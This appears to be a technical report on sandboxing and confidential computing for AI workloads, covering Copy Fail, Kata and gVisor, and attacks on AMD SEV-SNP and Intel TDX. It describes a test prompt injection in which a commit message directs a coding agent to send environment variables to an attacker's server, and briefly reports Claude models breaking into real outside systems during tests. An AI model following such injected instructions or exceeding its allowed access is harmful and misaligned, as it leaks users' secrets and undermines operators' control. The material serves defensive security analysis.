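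Copy Fail, or CVE-2026-31431, is a flaw in the Linux kernel's interface for cryptographic operations. It lets an unprivileged program change the page cache's copy of any file the program can read, four bytes at a time. CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) credits the discovery to Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori, with help from Theori's AI-based code scanner. The flaw had been in the kernel since 2017. Theori disclosed it on 29 April 2026, and in May the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

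The file on disk does not change, because the kernel doesn't register the altered memory as modified and so never writes it back. A scanner that checks files on disk finds nothing wrong, but programs that read the file through the cache get the altered version.

Containers make this worse because they can share cached files even when they start from different images. An image consists of layers, and a server stores each layer only once. In *Copy Fail*, Im (2026) gives the example of a web application built on a public Python image, which shares that image's cached files with any other container on the server built on the same image. When a container changes a shared file in the normal way, the file system first makes a private copy. Copy Fail skips that step, so the change can appear in every container on the server that reads the file. Im also used the flaw to get from an ordinary container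 to root on a Kubernetes server.

gVisor blocked the attack. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* report that Copy Fail affected its Kubernetes service but not containers in GKE Sandbox, the version of the service that uses gVisor. They give the same result for several other kernel flaws from that spring, including DirtyFrag and Fragnesia. Google is reporting on its own product here and describes no tests, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov also concluded that Copy Fail was unreachable from gVisor.

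Im attributes gVisor's protection to its separate kernel and the absence of a shared host page cache. The second reason is doubtful, because Abudraham and colleagues' timing attack worked under gVisor through that cache. A better explanation is that a program in gVisor cannot reach the faulty code. It would need to open a special kind of socket in the host's kernel, but the Sentry handles sockets itself.

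CERT/CC notes that a virtual machine's guest kernel may well be vulnerable to Copy Fail, but that an attacker cannot use the flaw to move directly from the guest to the host. This is because each guest normally has its own page cache. In July, Red Hat tried the attack on Kata.

### Red Hat's experiment

Eitan Geiger of Red Hat published the test in *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes*. He ran the same AI coding agent, OpenCode, in three pods on one cluster. All three used the same container image and the same model, Gemma4-31b, and differed only in their protection:

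- The Kata pod used OpenShift sandboxed containers, Red Hat's product based on Kata, with no filter on outgoing traffic.
- The OpenShell pod was an ordinary container running NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for AI agents. OpenShell restricts files and system calls and sends network traffic through a proxy, which in this test allowed connections only to the model's server.
- The combined pod ran OpenShell inside a Kata virtual machine.

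The first attack simulated a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that an AI agent reads. The commit message on a software patch asked the agent to read its environment variables, which can contain access keys, and send them to what looked like a compliance dashboard but was really a server Geiger had set up to record whatever it received. Geiger himself ran the command to send the data from each pod, rather than waiting for the model to be deceived.

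For the second attack, he adapted a public Copy Fail exploit to change a harmless text file. He then started a new, ordinary container from the same image on the same server and read the file there. If the text had changed, the attack had crossed from one container to another. He cleared the page cache between runs so that earlier changes could not affect later results.

| Attack | Kata only | OpenShell only | Both |
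|---|---|---|---|
| Sending environment variables to the attacker's server | Data leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Changing a shared file with Copy Fail | File unchanged | File changed in another container | File unchanged |

The leak from the Kata pod is unsurprising, because the command made a normal network connection and Kata does not inspect network traffic. OpenShell's proxy blocked the connection because the server was not on its list of allowed servers. OpenShell's restrictions did not help against Copy Fail, because they allowed the program to use the faulty kernel interface.

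The Copy Fail result is weaker evidence about Kata's virtual machine boundary than the table suggests, because the exploit did not change the file even inside the guest. There was no altered data for the boundary to contain. Geiger attributes this to virtiofs, which gave the exploit no valid target in the cache. A patched guest kernel would also have left the file unchanged, and his article does not give the guest kernel's version. Repeating the experiment with the files on a virtual disk and a guest kernel known to be vulnerable would test whether a successful change stays inside the virtual machine, as it probably would.

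Kata's settings could also change the outcome. An optional virtiofs mode called DAX lets a guest read files directly from the host's page cache. An early announcement, *virtio-fs released with Kata Containers support*, presents this as a way to avoid keeping a copy of the data in each virtual machine. But DAX also removes some of the separation that Geiger's explanation depends on. Kata's 2021 threat model describes DAX as experimental and off by default, and Red Hat's test did not examine it.

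A system call filter that blocked the faulty interface could have stopped this exploit in the OpenShell pod, at some risk to compatibility. Geiger argues that blocking the interface would break encryption libraries and other software. Im recommends blocking it and writes that most production workloads do not need it, though operators should check first. Docker made a similar change to its container engine, and *Mitigating CVE-2026-31431 ("Copy Fail") in Docker Engine* reports that the first attempt broke 32-bit programs. A filter would not have helped against a flaw in a part of the kernel that programs need, and for such flaws a separate kernel is the more general defence.

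Running the leak command directly was a reasonable way to test the proxy, because a network control should still work after the model has been deceived. The test doesn't show how often OpenCode and Gemma would have followed the hidden instructions. Red Hat sells the Kata-based product and works with NVIDIA, which makes OpenShell, so a result that favours using both is in both companies' interest. Geiger published the configuration files and scripts, so others can repeat the test.

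### Network access needs its own control

The Kata pod leaked data because nobody had restricted its network access, which can be done without OpenShell. According to Cloudfleet's *Kata Containers*, Kubernetes network policies apply to Kata pods as they do to others. These policies set which systems a pod may contact, so a suitable one should have blocked the connection to Geiger's server.

OpenShell's list of approved destinations had one entry in the experiment, but a working coding agent may also need software packages, documentation and a code repository, and an attacker can try to send data through any of them. In the Claude Cowork incident, the stolen documents went to an address on the approved list. A stricter proxy would also have to check which account receives the data, or limit how much can leave.

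A model can cause harm without escaping its runtime, as Anthropic's own tests showed in 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, the company disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real. A stronger runtime would not have stopped the models, because the connection was already open.

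### Costs and hardware requirements

Good measurements of Kata's overhead are hard to find. Kata Containers' comparison of VMMs rates start-up speed from "good" for QEMU to "best" for Dragonball but gives no times. A short delay matters little to an agent that works for several minutes, but it adds up if a system starts a new sandbox for every command.

*virtiofs memory accounting*, a message to Kata's mailing list, reports that QEMU used about 320 MB of memory for a pod with one simple container, and the two virtiofsd processes used another 14 MB. At that rate, a thousand pods would need more than 330 GB. The QEMU figure probably overstates Kata's overhead, because it includes memory used by the guest and its programs. The message also describes a puzzling result, in which two ways of counting memory gave very different totals. The test used QEMU, which Kata rates as the heaviest of its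 VMMs.

File access is slower in principle because requests that the guest cannot serve from its own cache must go to virtiofsd on the host and back. Programs that open many small files, such as software builds, should slow down the most. Kata's comparison of VMMs has no figures for this slowdown. DAX was designed to reduce it, but does so by sharing the host's page cache with the guest.

Kata also needs access to the processor's virtualization features, which a physical server provides directly. On a rented virtual machine, Kata needs nested virtualization, which means running one virtual machine inside another. Agent Sandbox lists this among the prerequisites for its Kata setup. Many companies rent virtual machines and cannot always get nested virtualization, which is partly why Tencent chose gVisor. Red Hat's peer pods avoid the problem by extending Kata to create the pod's virtual machine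 outside the rented one.

Some Kubernetes tools also need changes. The usual command for forwarding a network port to a pod does not work with Kata, according to Agent Sandbox, whose users have to send that traffic through a separate router.

Like gVisor, Kata on its own does not protect a workload from the operator, because the VMM runs on the host and has access to the guest's memory, including any model weights stored there. Operators can block that access by running the Kata pod inside a confidential VM, but Red Hat's *CVE-2026-41326* describes a flaw in Kata that still let an untrusted host overwrite programs inside the guest.

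## AMD SEV-SNP: how it shields a virtual machine, and how software on the host has broken it

SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) is AMD's technology for confidential VMs on its EPYC server processors. The original SEV encrypted a virtual machine's memory. SEV-ES encrypted the contents of its processor registers as well, and SEV-SNP also tries to stop the hypervisor from tampering with the memory.

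*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes three guarantees: the operator cannot read the virtual machine's memory, change it without detection, or deceive a remote customer about which software the machine started with. AMD does not promise that the virtual machine will keep running, because whoever controls the server can always switch it off.

Customers still have to trust AMD's chips, its microcode (updatable low-level instructions inside the processor) and the firmware of a security co-processor. They do not have to trust the hypervisor or the UEFI, the start-up firmware that replaced the BIOS. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde note in *FABRICKED* that AMD's documentation explicitly treats the UEFI as untrusted. An attack by host software therefore falls within AMD's threat model, even if it needs altered start-up firmware, but invasive physical attacks on a running machine do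 not. In a cloud, the same company usually runs the hypervisor and maintains the hardware, so a customer who distrusts the company's software must still trust its technicians, as Asad and colleagues point out.

### Memory keys and the security co-processor

The co-processor is the Platform Security Processor (PSP), a small ARM processor built into the EPYC chip. AMD now calls it the AMD Secure Processor. It starts before the main cores and runs firmware that AMD has signed. Software on the main cores, including the hypervisor, cannot read the PSP's internal state.

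For each confidential VM, the PSP generates a random encryption key and loads it into the memory controller over a connection that the hypervisor cannot use. The memory controller uses that key to encrypt and decrypt the VM's data. Whenever the VM pauses and the hypervisor takes over, the processor also saves the VM's registers in encrypted form.

Three generations of EPYC support SEV-SNP: the 7003 series (Zen 3, code-named Milan), the 8004 and 9004 series (Zen 4, mostly known as Genoa) and the 9005 series (Zen 5, or Turin). Milan uses 128-bit keys and the later chips use 256-bit keys.

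SEV-SNP always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same bytes, so a hypervisor that repeatedly reads those bytes can tell when a value changes and when it returns to an earlier state. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) combined this weakness with the hypervisor's ability to move encrypted pages around in memory to create a chosen-plaintext attack, in which an attacker learns a secret by comparing its encrypted form with that of known data. Newer chips offer ciphertext hiding, an option that stops the hypervisor from reading the encrypted bytes.

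### The table of page owners

Encryption alone does not prevent tampering, because the hypervisor controls which physical page of memory each address in the virtual machine maps to. It could save a copy of an encrypted page and restore it later. The page would decrypt correctly, and the program would keep running with old data, such as a list of passwords from before the administrator revoked one of them.

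SEV-SNP guards against this with the Reverse Map Table (RMP), a table in main memory with an entry for every 4 KB page. The entry records who owns the page, the address at which the virtual machine expects to find it, and whether the virtual machine has accepted it. A page goes through three steps:

1. The hypervisor assigns the page to the virtual machine, and the processor records this in the RMP.
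2. The virtual machine accepts the page with a special instruction.
3. The processor checks the entry when software uses the page. It blocks the hypervisor from writing to a page that belongs to the virtual machine. If the hypervisor puts a different page behind the address, that page lacks the virtual machine's acceptance, and the virtual machine gets an error instead of the wrong data.

The RMP also stores permissions for four privilege levels inside the virtual machine. A small security program at the highest level can block the guest's operating system from accessing certain pages, such as those that hold keys. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel through a bug still cannot read them.

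The RMP sits in ordinary memory, so its own entries have to mark its pages as off limits to the hypervisor. This protection works only once the PSP has written those entries, and three of the attacks below (RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior) interfere with that step.

### The measurement and the attestation report

A confidential VM gets its measurement at launch and can request attestation reports afterwards:

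1. The hypervisor gives the PSP the first pages of the virtual machine, usually its start-up firmware, and a policy. The policy sets, for instance, whether the operator may use debugging commands on the virtual machine.
2. The PSP encrypts each page with the virtual machine's key and adds the page's contents and position to a running hash. The final hash is the measurement.
3. Once the virtual machine is running, a program inside it asks the PSP for a report and supplies 64 bytes of its own choosing. If the customer's verifier has sent a random number, the program can put it here to prove that the report is new. It can also insert the hash of a public key, which ties the report to whoever holds the matching private key.
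4. The PSP fills in the remaining fields and signs the report.

| Field in the report | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Hash of the virtual machine's initial memory |
| Report data | The 64 bytes supplied by the program that asked for the report |
| Policy | Rules for the virtual machine, including whether debugging is allowed |
| Privilege level | The level inside the virtual machine from which the request came |
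| TCB version | Separate version numbers for parts of the PSP's firmware and for the microcode |
| Platform information | Flags about the server's configuration |
| Chip identity | A number unique to the processor |

The PSP signs with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which it derives from the firmware's version numbers and a secret seed burned into the chip's fuses during manufacture. A firmware update that raises a version number therefore gives the chip a new signing key. AMD supplies a certificate for each combination of chip and version.

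Firmware can derive the keys for its own version and older ones, but not for newer ones. An operator can reinstall an old version with a known flaw, but the chip then cannot sign a report under a newer version number. AMD's protection against rollback therefore lets the verifier see that the version is old, but the verifier has to set a minimum version and reject anything below it.

### Attacks on the co-processor's path to memory

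Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published five attacks that interfere with how the PSP reads and writes memory. None requires a device wired to the memory bus.

An EPYC processor consists of several pieces of silicon connected by a network called the Infinity Fabric. Its settings determine which component receives each read or write. On an ordinary server, the UEFI and the hypervisor can safely control many of these settings, and the UEFI has to, because it has the information about which devices the motherboard contains. SEV-SNP treats both as untrusted, yet the PSP's own reads and writes travel through the same network. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* identifies this as the common weakness behind several of the attacks.

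RMPocalypse, the earliest of the five, exploited the period before the RMP can protect itself. AMD's other barriers are meant to keep the main cores away from the table while the PSP fills it in, but they left a short gap. According to *RMPocalypse*, overwriting 8 bytes was enough to compromise the entire table. AMD reproduced the attack and attributed it to a race condition, in a statement that the server maker MiTAC Computing passed on to its customers.

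Fabricked exploits the settings that route some addresses on a server to memory and others to devices such as network cards. The PSP sets and locks the memory routes, while the UEFI sets the device routes. Schlüter and colleagues found that when both cover the same address, the device route takes precedence. An altered UEFI could therefore route the RMP's addresses to a device, so the PSP's writes never reached the table. The memory there still held only zeros, which placed no restrictions on the hypervisor.

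The attack works only if the server accepts an altered UEFI. To test this, the researchers replaced an unneeded part of their motherboard's firmware with code that showed two codes of their choice on the board's small status display. The codes appeared, and SEV-SNP still switched on. The team had also hoped to study how Intel checks these settings, but turned to AMD because Intel's mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. The lack of a similar published attack on Intel is therefore only weak evidence that Intel's design is safer.

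*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes a confused deputy attack, which tricks a privileged component into misusing its authority. The hypervisor changes the addresses of the chip's internal devices, such as the power management unit. When the PSP then writes to what should be ordinary memory, it changes settings inside the chip instead. AMD rates the flaw's severity at 8.5 out of 10 and lists running the attacker's code on the PSP among the possible consequences, according to its description reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-61972* (2026). The PSP creates the keys and signs the reports, so an attacker who controls it can defeat all three of SEV-SNP's guarantees. A related flaw in the same settings has fixes for all three EPYC generations, according to stack.watch's *Hardware* (2026).

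Staleus breaks freshness, the guarantee that memory returns the latest value written. The main cores keep recently written data in their caches before it reaches the memory modules, and the PSP normally reads the cached version. Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *STALEUS*, found that a hypervisor could change a setting so that the PSP read directly from the memory modules and got outdated data. If the PSP then copies a page, the virtual machine loses its most recent changes. Schlüter and Shinde used this to read and write memory in a virtual machine that had already passed attestation. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* adds that the attack depends on precise timing.

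| Attack | What the attacker must control | EPYC generations | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | Hypervisor | Zen 3, 4 and 5 affected | Forged attestation, access to memory, replay of old register contents | Firmware updates, such as MilanPI 1.0.0.H for Zen 3 |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and UEFI | Tested on Zen 5; fixes for Zen 3, 4 and 5 | Forged attestation, debug access to memory | 26 November to 15 December 2025 |
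| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Fixes for Zen 3, 4 and 5 | Changes to the chip's internal settings, possibly code execution on the PSP | Same firmware packages as for Fabricked |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and 5 affected | Reading and writing memory after attestation | 26 November and 15 December 2025 |
| Mior | Hypervisor, UEFI and a PCIe device | Tested on one Zen 5 chip | Debug access to memory, forged measurement | SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |

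The dates are those on which AMD released the fixes to server makers. Customers get them later, as BIOS updates for their particular servers.

### Mior: a start-up that finishes without errors

Fabricked causes the PSP's writes to be lost, whereas Mior redirects them to a device that can store them and return them later. *Mior* (2026) calls the attack software-only, though it uses a PCIe device such as a graphics card. An AI server normally has several GPUs, so an operator who wanted to steal model weights would probably already have a suitable device.

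The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes the tests. The team modified the server's BIOS to leave the memory-routing settings unlocked, then redirected the PSP's writes to a graphics card's memory. It chose a graphics card because it thinks the PSP reads the values back to check them. The card could return the right values, so the PSP noticed nothing wrong and the server started normally. In the real RMP, however, some entries never received their starting values, among them the one that keeps the hypervisor out of the RMP's own memory. The hypervisor could therefore rewrite the protections for other pages.

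The team tried two ways of using this. AMD's debugging commands have the PSP decrypt a virtual machine's memory for the operator, but only if the virtual machine's policy allows it. The researchers enabled debugging on a virtual machine whose policy forbade it, then used these commands to read and change its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts, across two test runs. AMD attributes RMPocalypse to a race condition and says that Staleus needs precise timing, but Mior's success rate suggests that an operator could rely on it.

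In the other test, the researchers copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one. The PSP then signed reports that described the harmless software.

Debug access and forged measurements expose the weights in different ways when a company releases them only after attestation. With debug access, the report can be accurate when the key broker checks it. The operator waits until the correct software has received the key and decrypted the weights, then reads them from memory. With a forged measurement, the report is already false when the broker checks it, so the broker sends the key directly to software the operator wrote. AMD's signature is genuine in both cases, so checking it more carefully would not help.

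Both tests also worked with ciphertext hiding turned on. That option stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but in the debugging test the hypervisor gets decrypted data from the PSP instead.

The researchers justify testing with a modified BIOS by pointing out that AMD explicitly distrusts this firmware. SEV-SNP does not check the BIOS, so the attestation report would not reveal the modification. A dishonest operator can install such a BIOS on its own servers. An intruder who has taken over only the hypervisor would also need a way to change the BIOS and restart the machine, so Mior is a bigger worry for customers who distrust the operator than for those who mainly fear a break-in.

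The team ran Mior on only one processor model, the EPYC 9135. It thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be affected, but it had no machines of those generations whose BIOS it could change. Mior is a separate flaw from Fabricked, and the fix for Fabricked does not address it.

### StackWarp and Skyfall: flaws inside the processor core

The RMP controls access to pages of memory, but a virtual machine also depends on the processor core that executes its instructions. Two attacks published in 2026 exploited the core rather than the RMP.

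StackWarp, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) at the CISPA research centre in Germany, breaks SEV-SNP's integrity protection. Programs keep temporary data and function return addresses in a region of memory called the stack, and the stack pointer marks the current position in it. AMD's cores track this pointer with a circuit called the stack engine. An undocumented control bit affects the circuit on every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5.

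The attack relies on simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets one core run two threads at the same time. Both threads share the control bit. If a confidential virtual machine runs on one thread, a malicious hypervisor can change the bit from the other and shift the virtual machine's stack pointer. The virtual machine then uses the wrong data or returns to the wrong place in the program. The RMP cannot detect this because the virtual machine is reading from the wrong position in its own memory, where every page still has the right owner and contents.

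According to The Hacker News (2026), an attacker could use this flaw to recover an RSA-2048 private key from a single faulty signature, bypass the password check in the remote-access program OpenSSH, and run code in the virtual machine's kernel. From there, the attacker could read any model weights in that virtual machine. AMD released microcode updates in July and October 2025, and firmware for some embedded processors was due in April 2026. On an unpatched server, the operator can turn SMT off. A customer can also require this by setting a confidential VM's policy to forbid the VM from running on a server with SMT enabled.

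Skyfall, an attack from a team at ETH Zurich and Google, breaks confidentiality. To save time, an AMD core uses a short hash of an address to predict which part of its cache holds the data. Different addresses can have the same hash, so the core may briefly use the wrong data before it detects the mistake. Earlier attacks used collisions between virtual addresses, which are the addresses programs use. *SKYFALL* shows that physical addresses and some addresses internal to the processor can also collide with virtual addresses, which can expose data that no program should be able to read.

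According to The Hacker News, this affects SEV-SNP when a hypervisor deliberately makes a confidential VM fail to start. By then the processor has already loaded part of the VM's saved state into the cache, and it leaves the data there without the usual clean-up, so the hypervisor can recover it. The team used this to read saved register values and, from a test VM, a disk-encryption key.

To capture the key, the researchers changed the virtual machine's kernel so that it paused while the key was in the registers. A real attacker could not change a customer's kernel this way, but the team says a known technique, SEV-Step, would let the hypervisor advance the virtual machine in small steps until the key appeared. The operator usually stores the customer's encrypted disk already, so a key taken from a few registers may be all it needs to read a model of several hundred gigabytes. AMD dates its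 microcode fix 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers platform firmware in November.

Other flaws have drawn less attention. AMD's *Stale Translation Lookaside Buffer (TLB) Entry Vulnerability* describes a bug that could make a confidential VM reuse address translations left over from another VM, and so read or write the wrong memory. AMD's February 2026 bulletin covers flaws found in audits by its own staff and outside firms. According to AMD (2026), one of these flaws could let a privileged attacker enable a debugging interface on the chip.

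AMD treats side channels differently. These attacks infer secrets from effects such as timing or power use. In *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, AMD places the reported methods outside SEV-SNP's threat model. PowerHooK, another side-channel attack, extracts bytes of encryption keys from small differences in power consumption. AMD replied that this was another way of exploiting known vulnerabilities and that the attack needs access to the processor's power readings. AMD doesn't promise to protect customers' sensitive code from such attacks by a hostile hypervisor, so their encryption software has to avoid revealing secrets through its timing or power use.

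### Severity scores and patch dates

AMD's scores make some of these attacks look less serious than they are for confidential computing. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives Fabricked 5.9 out of 10, and Staleus got 4.0. SecurityWeek reported that AMD rated StackWarp low severity. The standard scoring method gives a flaw a lower score if the attacker needs administrator rights. That makes sense for most software, where an administrator can already do almost anything, but SEV-SNP exists to protect customers from the administrator.

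AMD also scored Fabricked as a loss of integrity but not of confidentiality, although Schlüter and colleagues could both read and change arbitrary memory in the victim's virtual machine. A company that installs updates in order of their scores could leave its confidential servers exposed for too long.

The ETH Zurich team reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025. AMD began releasing fixes to server makers in late November and published its advisory on 14 April 2026. The delay gave operators time to update, but for about four months customers had no public advisory specifying which firmware version to demand. For Staleus, the advisory came on 9 June 2026, about six months after the fixes.

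### Telling a patched server from an unpatched one

A verifier can often recognize a patched machine from the version numbers in its attestation report. AMD's advisories list the minimum values in hexadecimal.

| Flaw | Processor | What the report should show |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | EPYC 7003 | SNP firmware version 0x1D or higher, and mitigation bit 4 |
| Fabricked | EPYC 8004 and 9004 | SNP firmware version 0x1C or higher |
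| Fabricked | EPYC 9005 | SNP firmware version 0x5 or higher |
| StackWarp | EPYC 9004 "Genoa" | Microcode version 0x56 or higher |
| StackWarp | EPYC 9005 "Turin" | Microcode version 0x51 or higher |
| Staleus | EPYC 8004, 9004 and 9005 | No value listed |

The Fabricked values come from the same advisory as the score, and the StackWarp values come from AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*. AMD shipped the Staleus and Fabricked fixes in the same firmware packages, so a verifier that enforces the Fabricked minimum probably also excludes most machines without the Staleus fix, but AMD does not confirm this.

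AMD keeps raising these minimum values. On EPYC 7003, it listed SNP firmware version 0x18 for CVE-2024-56161, an earlier flaw in how its processors check microcode updates. The minimum was 0x1B for RMPocalypse, according to Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, and is now 0x1D for Fabricked. A customer whose verifier still requires only 0x18 would accept machines vulnerable to RMPocalypse and Fabricked.

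The version check helps even against an attacker who can forge measurements. On an unpatched server, Fabricked lets the operator put a false measurement into the report, but the old firmware cannot compute the VCEK for a newer version. The report therefore carries an old version number, and a strict verifier rejects it. This works only after AMD has fixed the flaw and raised the version number. Before the fix for Mior, a server with the latest firmware was vulnerable but could still produce a report that met every published minimum.

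Flags such as the mitigation bit are weaker evidence that a fix is installed, because the VCEK does not depend on them. An attacker who can run code on the PSP could presumably set a flag without installing the fix.

### The root seed on EPYC Milan

Researchers have also broken the rollback protection on EPYC Milan, the first generation of chips with SEV-SNP. They chained several firmware flaws to run their own code on the PSP and extracted the secret seed from which the chip derives its signing keys. Asad and colleagues cite the result as evidence that trusting AMD's firmware carries a real risk for customers.

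Anyone who has the seed can compute that chip's VCEK for every firmware version, including versions with all current fixes. They can then sign a report with any measurement, any flags and any 64 bytes of report data, on an ordinary computer with no confidential VM running. The signature matches AMD's certificate for the chip, so a verifier that checks only the signature and version numbers cannot detect the forgery.

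AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) appears to address the same work. AMD states that the attack requires physical access and therefore falls outside SEV-SNP's threat model, but it released extra protections for Milan and later generations. AMD tells verifiers to check bit 5 of the platform information in the attestation report, which records that the server checked at start-up for memory addresses that secretly lead to the same place. On Milan, AMD did not raise the version number of the PSP's boot loader, so verifiers cannot use that number to tell a patched server from an unpatched one.

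AMD's point about physical access is less reassuring for attestation than for memory encryption. A physical attack on a customer's memory requires access to the server that the customer is using, whereas forging reports requires the seed from only one genuine chip, which could come from a second-hand server. TEE.fail, one of the attacks that use a device on the memory bus, raises the same problem. A firmware update cannot help once the seed has leaked, because the seed is fixed in the chip's fuses.

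A verifier can still limit the risk by rejecting any report whose chip identity is not on a list of processors known to be in a particular data centre. This would block forged reports from unlisted chips. The verifier could also refuse all reports from Milan processors, which is simpler but excludes every customer whose cloud provider still uses them.

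## Intel TDX: how it shields a virtual machine, and what Google's audit found

TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) is Intel's technology for confidential VMs, which Intel calls trust domains. It first appeared in the fourth generation of Xeon Scalable server processors, code-named Sapphire Rapids. Like AMD's SEV-SNP, it treats the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the BIOS as untrusted, and it does not guarantee that a VM will keep running. The main difference is that Intel's security software runs on the main cores in its own processor mode, while AMD's runs on a small co-processor inside the chip.

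### The TDX module

Most of that software is the TDX module, a program that Intel signs. It occupies a reserved range of memory that the hypervisor and attached devices cannot access. The hypervisor still controls when a confidential VM runs and how much memory it gets, but it has to call the module to carry out each operation. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen et al., 2023) calls the module "essentially a peer hypervisor" and points out that hypervisors are hard to write without bugs. Intel publishes the module's source code, so outside researchers can look for bugs in it.

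They cannot do the same for MCHECK, a routine that checks whether the BIOS has configured the server safely. Intel delivers MCHECK encrypted inside its microcode updates and has not published the source code. The check is important because Fabricked, one of the attacks on AMD, relied on an altered BIOS that could misroute memory.

A virtual machine's memory addresses are translated twice. The guest's kernel controls the first translation, and on an ordinary server the hypervisor controls the second, which gives the real location in memory. Under TDX, the module controls the page table for the second translation. The hypervisor can request that the module add a page or block access to one, but it cannot edit the table, so it cannot secretly swap one page for another. AMD leaves this table with the hypervisor and checks each access against a list of page owners.

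Each confidential VM has its own encryption key in the memory controller, and the upper bits of a physical address select the key. If the hypervisor reads the VM's memory, it gets a fixed pattern instead of the encrypted bytes. On AMD's chips, hiding the encrypted bytes is optional and available only on newer models.

TDX does not stop the hypervisor from overwriting the VM's memory, but it detects the change when the VM next reads the data. It can do this in two ways:

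- With logical integrity, the hardware keeps a hidden bit that marks memory as belonging to a confidential VM. A write by other software changes the bit, and the VM then gets an error instead of the altered data.
- With cryptographic integrity, the memory controller also stores a short checksum that depends on a secret key. This can catch an attacker who alters the memory modules directly, because the attacker cannot compute a matching checksum.

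Neither method guarantees that data is current, because a physical attacker can restore old data together with its old checksum. Researchers have since forged TDX measurements with a device that drops memory writes.

### From measurement to quote

The module measures a confidential VM in two stages. It first hashes the VM's initial pages, as AMD's co-processor does, to produce the build-time measurement, MRTD. These pages usually contain little more than start-up firmware. The VM can run only after the module has finalized the MRTD.

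Software that loads later goes into four run-time measurement registers (RTMRs), which *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes. A program in the VM cannot set an RTMR to a value of its choice. It can only extend the register, which means that the module combines the old value with the hash of a new item and hashes the result:

new RTMR = SHA-384(old RTMR followed by the hash of the new item)

The final value depends on every item and their order, so a program cannot erase the record of what started before it. The verifier receives a log of the items, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the register's value.

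A customer who checks only the MRTD may therefore learn which firmware started, but not which kernel or serving program. The RTMRs can also identify the kernel and serving program if each program records the next one before starting it. A compromised kernel cannot remove its own entry, but it can start other software without recording it.

Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* describes how these values reach the customer:

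1. A program in the VM requests a report from the hardware. The report contains the measurements and security settings, as well as data that the program supplies.
2. A service on the host passes the report to the quoting enclave, a small protected program that runs under SGX, Intel's older TEE technology.
3. The quoting enclave confirms that the report comes from the same machine and signs it with a key that Intel vouches for. The signed report is the quote.
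4. The verifier checks the signature, the versions of the TCB components, the measurements and the supplied data.

The service on the host is untrusted, but the enclave would detect any change the service made to the report. The enclave must be secure, so TDX attestation depends on SGX as well as the TDX module. An attacker who stole the enclave's signing key could sign false quotes even if the module had no bugs.

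### Google's two reviews

Google rents out TDX machines and has reviewed the technology twice with Intel's help. For the 2023 review, Aktas and colleagues spent nine months examining version 1.0. They had no test hardware, so they worked from source code and documentation. They considered 81 possible lines of attack and confirmed ten security issues. The most serious was in the program that initializes TDX, which mishandled interrupts as it left its privileged mode. Untrusted code could use this flaw to run in that mode and compromise every confidential VM on the machine. Intel fixed the confirmed issues before the production release.

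The second review covered version 1.5 and took five months in 2025. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) focuses on two new features. Live migration moves a running confidential VM to another server, so an operator can do maintenance without shutting the VM down. Partitioning lets a confidential VM contain smaller virtual machines. Version 1.5 added 34,862 lines of code to the module, and customers have to trust all of that code even if they don't use the new features.

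This time the team had a server that supported TDX. They wrote a set of tools, TDXplore, to send the module unusual sequences of requests and test working exploits. They also used conventional code-analysis tools, which found little, and Google's Gemini models.

Gemini was most useful in the search for Spectre flaws. These arise because a processor saves time by guessing the outcome of a check and continuing before the check finishes. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache and can reveal secret data. The team gave Gemini each of the module's 97 relevant functions, along with the matching part of the specification. This produced about 200 reports in about five hours. Almost half were duplicates, and many others described patterns that were hard to exploit or exposed only data the attacker could already read.

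Sorting the reports took three days and left 16 code patterns. Intel had already fixed nine of them, and two would be exploitable only on different hardware. The other five were new, and they led to three of the review's five vulnerabilities. Gemini also looked for memory errors, but its reports often contained plausible mistakes that took a long time to check. These results are for models from 2025. The team used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could not process the module's whole source code at once.

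| Vulnerability | Severity (out of 10) | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-30513 | 7.9 | Turn on debugging during a migration and take over the VM |
| CVE-2025-32007 | 4.4 | Read up to 8 KB of the module's own memory |
| CVE-2025-27572 | 4.1 | Leak the module's memory through a Spectre flaw, from inside a VM |
| CVE-2025-32467 | 4.1 | Leak partial information through a Spectre flaw, from the hypervisor |
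| CVE-2025-27940 | 4.1 | Test guesses about secret data through a Spectre flaw, from the hypervisor |

Valamehr (2026), in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, counts another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements. Some have no effect on TDX's security guarantees. For example, a hypervisor can make the TDX module shut down, but it can already switch off the server.

### Turning on debugging during a migration

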